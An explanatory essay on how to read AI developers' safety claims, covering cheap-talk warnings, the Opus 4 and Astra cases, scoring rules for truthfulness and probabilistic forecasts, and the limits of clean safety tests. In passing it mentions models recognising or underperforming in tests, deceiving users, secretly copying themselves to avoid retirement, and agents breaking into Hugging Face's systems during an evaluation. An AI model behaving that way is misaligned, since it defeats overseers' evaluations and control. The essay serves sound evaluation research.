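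Two broad messages can work, however. Suppose the developer says "poor" if Heron's safety is below 0.3 and "good" if it is above. Readers set their trust at the average of the range, which is 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good". If Heron's safety is exactly 0.3, the developer would like a trust of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Below 0.3 it prefers "poor" and above 0.3 it prefers "good", so it has no reason to lie.

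With this conflict of interest, no arrangement with three or more messages is stable. If the developer wanted only 0.02 of extra trust, up to five messages would be possible. If it wanted 0.25 or more, readers could learn nothing from its messages. The reassuring message, "good", is also the vaguer one because it covers everything from 0.3 to 1.

So a developer's vagueness need not be carelessness, and asking it to choose more exact words won't help much if nobody can check them. Readers can instead look at what the developer does. Michael Spence argued in his 1973 work on job markets that an action that takes money or effort can be informative if it is worthwhile for some people and not for others. Suppose that after saying "we cannot rule out danger", the developer in the earlier example stops work on 80 percent of the dangerous models and 20 percent of the harmless ones. A reader who hears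 the warning and sees the work stop should raise their probability that the model is dangerous from 20 percent to 75 percent. If the work continues, that probability should be about 16 percent, lower than before the warning.

If the developer's own policy requires it to stop work whenever it gives the warning, seeing the work stop adds no information beyond the warning itself, because the work would have stopped whether the model was dangerous or harmless. Having to stop work still discourages the developer from giving the warning about harmless models, but it also tempts the developer to say nothing about dangerous ones.

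### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but "could not rule out the need". The relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described the concern as a novice terrorist making a far more destructive weapon.

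Anthropic gave this warning about Claude Opus 4 but not about every model. It had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier that year, to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and it found that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model in the same family as Opus 4, did not approach the level of concern. The warning was therefore informative about Opus 4, although three models are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio.

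Readers could learn more from the test results than from "could not rule out", because the results show how close the model was to Anthropic's limit. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer on the models, people in a trial about acquiring biological weapons scored 63 percent on average with help from Opus 4 and 25 percent without it. That is a 2.53-fold improvement, compared with 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4. The limit was 2.8, and both scores in the Opus 4 trial had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the true factor could easily have been higher. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, still asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion.

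The safeguards were certainly a burden. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, plus classifiers (smaller models that screen what users ask and what the model answers) that use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. But after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them early, so it would probably have used them even if Opus 4 were harmless. The safeguards are therefore good evidence that Anthropic expected its models to become dangerous soon and was prepared to accept the burden of protection, but weak evidence about Opus 4 itself. Readers learned more about the model from Anthropic's words than from its safeguards, although the safeguards did far more to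 reduce the risk.

Anthropic also made a more definite claim, that it had ruled out the need for the next standard, ASL-4. But *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, although in 2023 it had promised to do so before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the standards worked. Whether or not the promise still applied, outsiders can learn little from a claim to have ruled out the need for a standard that has no public definition.

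### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The announcement mentions internal evaluations and expert assessments but gives no test figures.

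Readers could tell that the warning was not a stock phrase, because OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level of High. The definition is also fairly specific, so the warning was more useful than "we cannot rule out danger" would have been.

The actions are harder to interpret because OpenAI was dealing with another problem at the same time. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that did not involve Astra. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the pause to the break-in. The company would have had good reason to pause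 even if Astra had been harmless, so the pause is weak evidence about Astra.

Some of the other precautions are better evidence. After deciding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI began to monitor all of the model's tool use, not just its training and evaluations. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and a significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that was privately confident that Astra was harmless would have had less reason to accept the extra computation and the delays, although after the break-in it might have accepted some of this just to look careful.

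On 1 September OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with the claim that Astra meets the Critical threshold, and this time it gave evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser.

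OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check whether the flaws are real. This part of the announcement is therefore close to the verifiable disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom described, while the August statement was mostly cheap talk with some costly precautions attached. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI would also give the most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers at first.

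OpenAI confirmed its August statement 25 days later. But OpenAI made both judgements, so this was not an independent check, and a single case can't show how often such warnings turn out to be right. The most useful addition to the record would be a warning that proved unnecessary. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. If developers regularly published such conclusions, readers could begin to estimate how often "cannot rule out" refers to a model below the threshold.

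## How can claims be scored so that vagueness earns nothing?

A good score for safety claims has to penalize errors and also reward how informative a claim is. If a regulator scored developers only by the share of their published safety claims that turned out to be true, a developer that wrote only sentences like "Heron is safe, or our tests missed something" would score 100 percent. One that made fifty definite predictions and got forty-five right would score 90 percent and rank lower, although readers would have learned far more from it.

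### Separate grades for truth and informativeness

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models tell the truth, using 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false, so a model that always answers "No comment" is perfectly truthful. It therefore also scores whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

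| | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (a version of GPT-3) | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Human participant | 87% | 7% | 6% |

Graded only for truth, the model would have scored 58 percent and the human 94. The second grade shows that most of the model's true answers were evasions. Changing the instructions before the questions significantly changed how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. So instructions that made it more truthful mostly replaced falsehoods with evasions.

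Larger models were generally less truthful but more informative. Asked about breaking a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck. These models are long obsolete, but grading truthfulness and informativeness separately is still a good way to catch a source that avoids errors by not answering the question.

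### What a wrong answer should cost

Two grades don't settle how many evasions are as bad as one falsehood. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so an evasion scores the same as a falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards guessing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure scores higher than an equally knowledgeable model that admits it doesn't know.

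Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a passable answer containing invented facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four other benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. It adds that developers sometimes train models on the same questions, and then the scoring rule directly trains the model to guess.

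Right-or-wrong grading thus has the opposite fault to grading for truth alone, which rewards silence. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty between the two. Each question would state a confidence target t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. Someone with probability p of being right then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A target of 50 percent makes the penalty 1 point, and a target of 90 percent makes it 9. (For 75 percent the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

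Several newer tests use penalties like this. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divides by the number of questions, so a model that always declines scores zero and one that is wrong more often than right scores below zero. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, deducts 4 points for an error, so answering raises a system's expected score only if it is more than 80 percent confident. The systems were not told about the penalty because the test was meant to measure how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues would state the penalty, since a test-taker who doesn't know it can't decide how confident to be before answering. A regulator scoring developers would have the same reason to announce its penalties in advance.

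Other tests still report two separate scores. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, measures how much a model knows and how often it declines to answer when it can't give the right answer. By the developer's own figures, the Jais models mostly decline then, while two of the three leading models in the comparison nearly always guess. The score for declining would be useless alone, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

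*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that no scoring rule can solve the problem, because a language model has no way to detect when it lacks grounds for an answer and should decline. That is probably too strong, since Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models' internal activations help predict whether their answers are accurate. In any case, the objection concerns how to build a better model. A scorer doesn't need to know how a model or developer decides when to make a claim, because either will lose points for making claims at the wrong times.

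### Scoring a probability

"Right", "wrong" and "don't know" are still crude categories for safety claims, which often concern risks that nobody can be sure about. A developer that thinks Heron has a 20 percent chance of causing an incident can state that probability instead of having to choose between predicting an incident and saying nothing. A scoring rule can then compare the probability with what happens.

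The most common rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a forecaster who saw a 60 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2018. The forecaster would score 0.16 if Assad fell and 0.36 if he stayed, as he did.

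The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe. Suppose a developer believes that the probability of an incident is p but reports q. Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so exaggerating the risk or playing it down worsens the expected score.

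Some rules that look equally sensible are not proper. If the score were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, without squaring, a developer that believed the risk was 20 percent would expect a score of 0.32 for saying so and 0.20 for claiming there was no risk. Lower scores are better, so this rule would reward false reassurance.

Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is −log₂ of the probability that the reporter gave to what happened, measured in bits. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more severely. A reporter who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

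### Ten models and two incidents

Suppose developers release ten models, and two of them cause an incident within a year. Four people had published forecasts:

- Ana gave every model a 20 percent chance of causing an incident.
- Ben gave 50 percent to four models, which included the two that caused incidents, and 0 percent to the other six.
- Chloe picked out the same four models as Ben but gave each of them 90 percent.
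- Dan gave every model 10 percent.

Ana's average Brier score is 0.16, because she scores 0.04 on eight models and 0.64 on two. Ben scores 0.25 on four models and 0 on six, which averages 0.10. Both are perfectly calibrated, because at each probability they gave, the events happened exactly that often. But Ana's forecasts couldn't have helped anyone choose between the ten models, whereas someone using Ben's could have cleared six of them.

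In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these two qualities. Put all the cases with the same stated probability f into a group. Let w be the group's share of all cases, o the share of the group in which the event happened, and b the share of all cases in which it happened. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ w(f − o)²

resolution = Σ w(o − b)²

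uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability measures calibration error, so a lower number is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
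| Chloe | 0.064 | 0.06 | 0.164 |
| Dan | 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 |

Chloe scores slightly worse than Ana because she was badly overconfident, but her forecasts were as good as Ben's at separating the models. A reader who knew from her record that her "90 percent" events happen about half the time could read each 90 as a 50 and get Ben's forecasts. Ana's can't be improved in this way, because they contain no information about how the models differ. Under the logarithmic rule, resolution would be the mutual information between forecasts and outcomes. Ben's forecasts would remove 0.32 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each model, and Ana's would remove none.

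A scorer can measure how much each reporter improves on the base rate, the overall frequency of incidents. The usual formula divides the Brier score by the uncertainty and subtracts the result from 1. It gives Ben 37.5 percent, Ana zero and Chloe minus 2.5 percent. A developer that writes "the risk is low" about all ten models can't score above zero, whatever number readers attach to "low". The scorer should also treat any claim without a probability as a forecast of the base rate. Otherwise, developers could protect their average by giving numbers only when they were confident.

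Zero is a little harsh on Ana, because knowing the base rate is useful. Someone who knew nothing about AI incidents and said 50 percent for every model would have scored 0.25. But the base rate describes models in general, and people read a report on Heron to learn about Heron.

Someone other than the developer should choose the questions. Otherwise, the developer could pick only questions with near-certain answers, such as whether Heron will still answer questions next month, and get an almost perfect Brier score. Readers could detect this because the score's uncertainty term would be close to zero.

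### Verbal risk terms as coarse probabilities

The risk terms in system cards, such as "low" or "high", can be treated as probabilities rounded to a few broad categories. This rounding loses information because readers don't know where the categories begin and end, and even if they did, they couldn't recover the original number.

Sherman Kent, who worked on the CIA's intelligence estimates, discovered in 1951 how serious the first problem was. An estimate had described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* recounts that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the board that had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged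 from 20 to 80 percent.

The attack never came, so a forecast of 20 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 80 percent a score of 0.64. "Serious possibility" couldn't be scored. The board members had agreed on the phrase but not on an estimate, so any of them could have felt vindicated whatever happened.

Kent drew up a table that assigned numbers to five terms. "Probable", for example, meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. He wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban expressions such as "distinctly possible", which let writers hint at odds without committing to any. Colleagues he called the "poets" objected that the table gave language a false precision, and he gave up hope of printing it in every estimate. He admitted they were right that many readers would ignore the definitions, however carefully writers followed them.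 Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey that found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has since tried Kent's remedy. It publishes a definition of each term, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues reported that lay readers in 24 countries, shown sentences from IPCC reports, took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Readers understood the terms more accurately when the numerical range appeared next to the term in the sentence, so a glossary at the back of a system card is probably not enough.

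The second kind of loss remains even if every reader knows the definitions. To measure it, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts that volunteers made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the category that a verbal term would cover, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. The table gives the mean increase, with the median in brackets. "Superforecasters" are the top 2 percent of participants in each year.

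| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as with "we assess that ..." | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |
| Three, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 12% (7%) | 236% (55%) |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40% (10%) |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters most, because they more often had good reason to give a very high or very low number. Suppose someone correctly believes that an event has a 2 percent chance. With three equal categories, this becomes "low", whose midpoint is about 17 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score rises about seventyfold, from 0.0004 to 0.028. Statements about severe AI accidents are likely to involve similarly low probabilities. A three-level rating would put risks of one in four and one in a million in the same category.

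The "poets" might reply that precise numbers encourage people to be more certain than they should be, and there is some evidence for this. Among ordinary forecasters, rounding the most extreme estimates to seven equal categories slightly improved the median score, which suggests that many were too extreme. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested national security professionals and found that having to give numbers made them more overconfident, particularly the poor estimators. But people who received numbers from others became less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. On balance this favours publishing numbers, because readers can correct for a reporter's overconfidence if they know the reporter's record, as with Chloe, but they can't correct a phrase with no agreed meaning.

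No group in the tournament answered in words, so the results show how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded, but not how people would have forecast if limited to verbal terms.

### Weakening a claim until it is probably true

Someone who doesn't want to attach a probability to each claim can instead choose an acceptable error rate and weaken the claims until they meet it. Conformal methods do this with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied them to GPT-4's answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

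Their method splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for example by generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many repeat the claim. It then deletes every claim that scores below a cut-off and joins the rest. To set the cut-off, the researchers use answers that people have checked. For each one, they find the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims. With 50 checked answers and a target of 80 percent, they sort the 50 cut-offs from lowest to highest and use the 41st.

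This works because the cut-off needed for a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions before, between and after the sorted ones. The chance that the 41st cut-off is strict enough is therefore at least 41 in 51, or just over 80 percent. This guarantee is an average over many questions and does not show whether a particular answer is right.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 biography requests, 50 real search queries and 50 mathematics problems. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. The method raised that share to about 80 percent while keeping around half of the claims. For the search queries, it raised the share of answers free of false claims by about 15 percentage points and deleted a quarter of the claims. For the mathematics problems, the increase was about the same, and it deleted only a tenth.

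An empty answer counts as correct in this system because it contains nothing false. The guarantee also holds for any scoring method, even a random one. A bad scoring method needs a stricter cut-off, which deletes more true claims along with the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the output can become "uninformative or even empty". Someone who knows only that a system meets an 80 percent target therefore can't tell whether it detects its errors well or has deleted nearly everything.

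*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) rewrites doubtful claims in vaguer terms instead of deleting them. One example starts with the claim that a man called Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. Raising the required confidence changes this to "born in the year 1994", which loses about 8.5 bits of information if all days of the year are equally likely. Raising it further leaves only the claim that his birthday is not a typical or common birthdate, which is close to a tautology.

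These rewritten claims raised the biographies' scores on FActScore, a widely used measure of the share of claims in a text that are true. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that trivial claims can inflate FActScore. In another of their experiments, an ordinary model asked to be less specific tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

Specificity also distinguishes conformal methods from one another, since they can all meet the same target. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true, because an argument can stop making sense when a step is missing. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) claims that its method keeps more of an answer's usefulness at a given target than deleting claims afterwards does, especially when the claims depend on one another.

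A developer could make a similar promise that 95 percent of its safety claims will prove true. It might start with "Heron deceives its user in fewer than one conversation in a thousand", weaken this to "Heron rarely deceives users" and end with "Heron may sometimes deceive users". Each change makes the promise easier to keep without changing the 95 percent figure. Readers therefore need to know how specific the remaining claims are as well as their error rate. The developer could publish the share of its draft claims that it removed or weakened, or report how many bits of information each remaining claim carries.

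### Too few outcomes

All these scores require somebody to find out what happened. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses it. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a large number of such predictions can show which is more likely. Ten models are far too few. If each of Ben's four models really had a 50 percent chance of causing an incident, exactly two would cause one only 37.5 percent of the time, so a perfect forecaster would usually look miscalibrated.

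This problem is much worse for catastrophes. Suppose one developer puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in a thousand per model, another puts it at one in a million, and the first is right. If both forecast for 100 models over a year, there is a 90 percent chance that no catastrophe happens. Both then have nearly perfect scores, and the developer that underestimated the risk scores slightly better. If one catastrophe does happen, the Brier score still hardly separates them, because both receive a penalty of almost one point for it. The logarithmic score separates them clearly, with penalties of about 10 and 20 bits, but only after a catastrophe has happened.

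Warnings can also prevent the outcomes that would have confirmed them. If Heron's developer reports a 30 percent risk of a serious attack and adds safeguards in response, the absence of an attack doesn't show that 30 percent was too high. The developer could restate its forecast as the risk without safeguards, but nobody could score that forecast unless Heron was released without them.

The tournament that Friedman and colleagues analysed avoided these problems by asking only questions that judges could settle during the study. On average, participants made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed. Developers could make similar scoreable forecasts, such as the probability that outside testers will get past Heron's safeguards within 90 days, or its score on a test it has not yet taken. Researchers already score AI systems' predictions of their own behaviour in this way. A developer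 with good resolution on such questions has shown that it knows something about how its models differ, which is a reason to take its other numbers more seriously. It could still be badly wrong about catastrophes, because predicting them may require quite different evidence and skills.

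## What does a safety test establish when it finds nothing?

"Heron is safe, or our tests missed something" is a poor sentence to publish, but it is an accurate reading of a clean test result. When Heron's developer looks for a dangerous property and doesn't find it, at least one of these is true:

- Heron doesn't have the property.
- The elicitation was too weak to bring it out.
- The test didn't cover the cases in which the property appears, or tried them too few times.
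- Heron behaved differently because it was in a test.

Models can sometimes recognise a test or underperform in one, so even the last possibility deserves some weight.

A positive result is more conclusive than a failure to find anything. If Heron writes a working attack on a server during a test, then it can write one, even if the testers prompted it badly and left out most of the relevant cases. Capability tests can therefore show that a model can do something, but showing that it can't requires further assumptions. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, acknowledged this limit when it evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Neither model exceeded the best public model METR had tested, but METR added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that the testers "failed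 to find significant evidence" of autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models. This wording is honest, but it doesn't indicate how likely the tests were to detect such capabilities if the model had them.

### Sensitivity

Suppose that 10 percent of new models are dangerous and that a test never raises a false alarm. If s is the test's sensitivity, the probability that a model is dangerous after a clean result is

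0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9]

The table applies this to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Sensitivity | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 9.1% |
| 60% | 40 | 900 | 4.3% |
| 95% | 5 | 900 | 0.6% |

A developer could truthfully write "we found no evidence of danger" about every model that passed, whichever test it used. But passing the least sensitive test barely changes the probability that a model is dangerous, while passing the most sensitive one divides it by about 18.

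Each way of missing a danger lowers the sensitivity, and the effects multiply. Suppose that, if Heron is dangerous, there is a 90 percent chance that the elicitation is good enough to show it, an 80 percent chance that the test covers the right cases, and an 85 percent chance that Heron behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. If these are independent, the sensitivity is only 61 percent, even though each chance is fairly high. A clean result then leaves a 4.1 percent chance that Heron is dangerous. Perfect elicitation would raise the sensitivity to 68 percent and lower the chance of danger to 3.4 percent. So a developer that works on only one weakness soon gains little from further work.

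### Severity

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo bases her theory of evidence on a similar idea, developed most fully in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Under her severity requirement, a test result supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. By this standard, a clean result from a test with 10 percent sensitivity gives no real support to "Heron is harmless", because the test would probably have come back clean even if Heron were harmful.

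A Bayesian, who starts with a prior probability and updates it on the evidence, agrees with Mayo that such a test is nearly worthless, but they judge the claim itself differently. Someone who was already 99 percent sure that a spelling checker can't help build a weapon will stay that sure after a test that could never have found anything. The Bayesian still considers the claim very probable, while Mayo considers it untested, however probable it is. Her distinction between probable and tested claims is useful to readers of evaluation reports, where a conclusion may appear below a long table of results yet rest almost entirely on what the developer believed beforehand.

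One weakness of severity is that it ignores how plausible the claim was before the test. Suppose investigators have good reason to think there is a 90 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and it then passes a test with 95 percent sensitivity and no false alarms. The claim that the model is harmless has passed a fairly severe test, but there is still a 31 percent chance that it is dangerous, which is too high to justify releasing it. Anyone making a decision therefore needs the prior as well as the severity.

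How severe a test is depends on the exact claim it is used to support. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a test in which the model had to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic would rule out the ability to do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours only if fewer than 20 percent of attempts scored above a set mark. Four of 30 attempts (13 percent) did, which Anthropic called below the threshold but close to it.

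If the model's true success rate had been exactly 20 percent, it would have had four or fewer successes in 30 attempts about a quarter of the time. The severity of the claim that the true rate is below 20 percent is therefore about 74 percent, assuming the elicitation was good. Anthropic had stronger evidence from another test, in which the model solved an average of 9.65 out of 42 harder programming problems. The threshold was half of the problems, and luck is a much less likely explanation for a gap that wide.

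### No failures in 300 trials

When a test finds no failures, the number of trials determines how low an upper bound it can put on the failure rate. If a model fails independently with probability p in each trial, the probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 percent when p is approximately 3/n, which is therefore the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 percent. For the 500 scenarios in which Heron showed no deception, it is about 0.6 percent.

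The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true rate were 1 percent or more, 300 clean trials would happen at most about 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 1 percent. That conclusion also requires a suitable prior, such as the assumption before testing that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

The same 300 trials test some claims more severely than others. The claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 passes with a severity of 95 percent, but the severity falls to 78 percent for "below 1 in 200" and 26 percent for "below 1 in 1,000". A claim that Heron deceives users less than once in a million conversations would need about three million clean trials to reach 95 percent. Even low failure rates matter because widely used models hold many conversations. If Heron had a million a day, a deception rate of 0.6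 percent would mean 6,000 deceptions every day, and the developer's 500 clean scenarios could not exclude that rate with the usual confidence.

For misuse, even a low failure rate can be too high, because attackers can keep trying. If a safeguard fails in 1 percent of independent attempts, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting past it at least once.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the model will meet after release. The trials are not independent if the developer wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each ten times. In the worst case, rewording doesn't change what the model does, so 300 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound is about 10 percent.

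A difference between the test and ordinary use is a worse problem, because running more trials doesn't fix it. Suppose Heron never deceives anyone in the kinds of conversation the test includes, which make up 95 percent of its use. The other 5 percent are long tasks the test leaves out, and Heron deceives its user in 40 percent of those. Its overall rate of deception is then 2 percent. The developer could run 300,000 trials instead of 300 and report an upper bound of one in 100,000, but the true rate would be 2,000 times higher.

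Gaps in coverage seem to be common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81 percent) test only for known kinds of risk, with triggers chosen in advance. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The main result of 166 benchmarks was a simple pass or fail rate. The reviewers prefer to call this an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, because it describes how a model responded to particular prompts. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant requests occur in real use, models with similar scores could differ about tenfold in estimated risk.

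The test conditions may also be very different from those in which the model will be used. Many safety tests consist of a few lines describing a situation and a question about what the model would do. After release, a developer or customer may run the same model as an agent, in software that gives it a stream of information, a memory and tools for taking action. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the model's answers are unlikely to represent the agent's behaviour, because the inputs, possible actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing all differ.

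In one of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will retire it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in a real office would have to infer its retirement from a colleague's email about a new version, which arrives among emails about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and would have to think of copying itself without anyone offering the option. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their arguments and evidence are preliminary and that nobody yet knows how well questionnaire answers carry over to agents' behavior. But applying a rule-of-three bound from 300 questionnaire answers to that behavior assumes that they carry over perfectly.

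### How far elicitation can move a score

The effect of elicitation is easier to measure, because other testers can try the same tasks with the same model. Stein-Perlman collected several cases from 2024 and 2025 in which better elicitation, or a different way of counting attempts, greatly raised a score. The models are now old, but the cases show how much a published score could understate what a model could do.

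In the most extreme case, Meta released a set of cybersecurity tests in 2024 and concluded that none of the language models it had tried did very well and that they were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their current state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. Meta had given each model a program's source code and asked for a single input that would exploit or crash the program. The model could not write out any reasoning, run code or correct a near miss, although human security researchers work by trial and error.

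The Project Zero researchers built a framework that let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked automatically whether a proposed solution worked. The table gives scores, out of a maximum of 1, on tests of buffer overflows, a common flaw that lets an over-long input overwrite neighbouring memory.

| | Meta's published score | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | New framework, 1 attempt | New framework, 20 attempts |
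|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5 percent to 100 percent with only ten attempts. Extra attempts at the original prompt achieved little, so most of the improvement came from the tools and the room to reason. The original prompt had also obscured the difference between the two models, which looked almost identical after 20 attempts. With the new framework, one solved everything and the other hardly improved.

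Small details of the prompt could matter as much as the tools. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 after 20 attempts in the new framework. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score rose to 0.72.

However, a higher score isn't always more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on a second set of tests, about more advanced memory errors, but some of the programs contained an unintended shortcut. After the researchers removed it, the score fell to 0.55. They also thought that models would have to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work, so Meta's conclusion about the danger may have been right. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model didn't have dangerous capabilities but criticises the reasoning, because Meta would probably have got similarly low scores from a model much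 more capable than its tests suggested.

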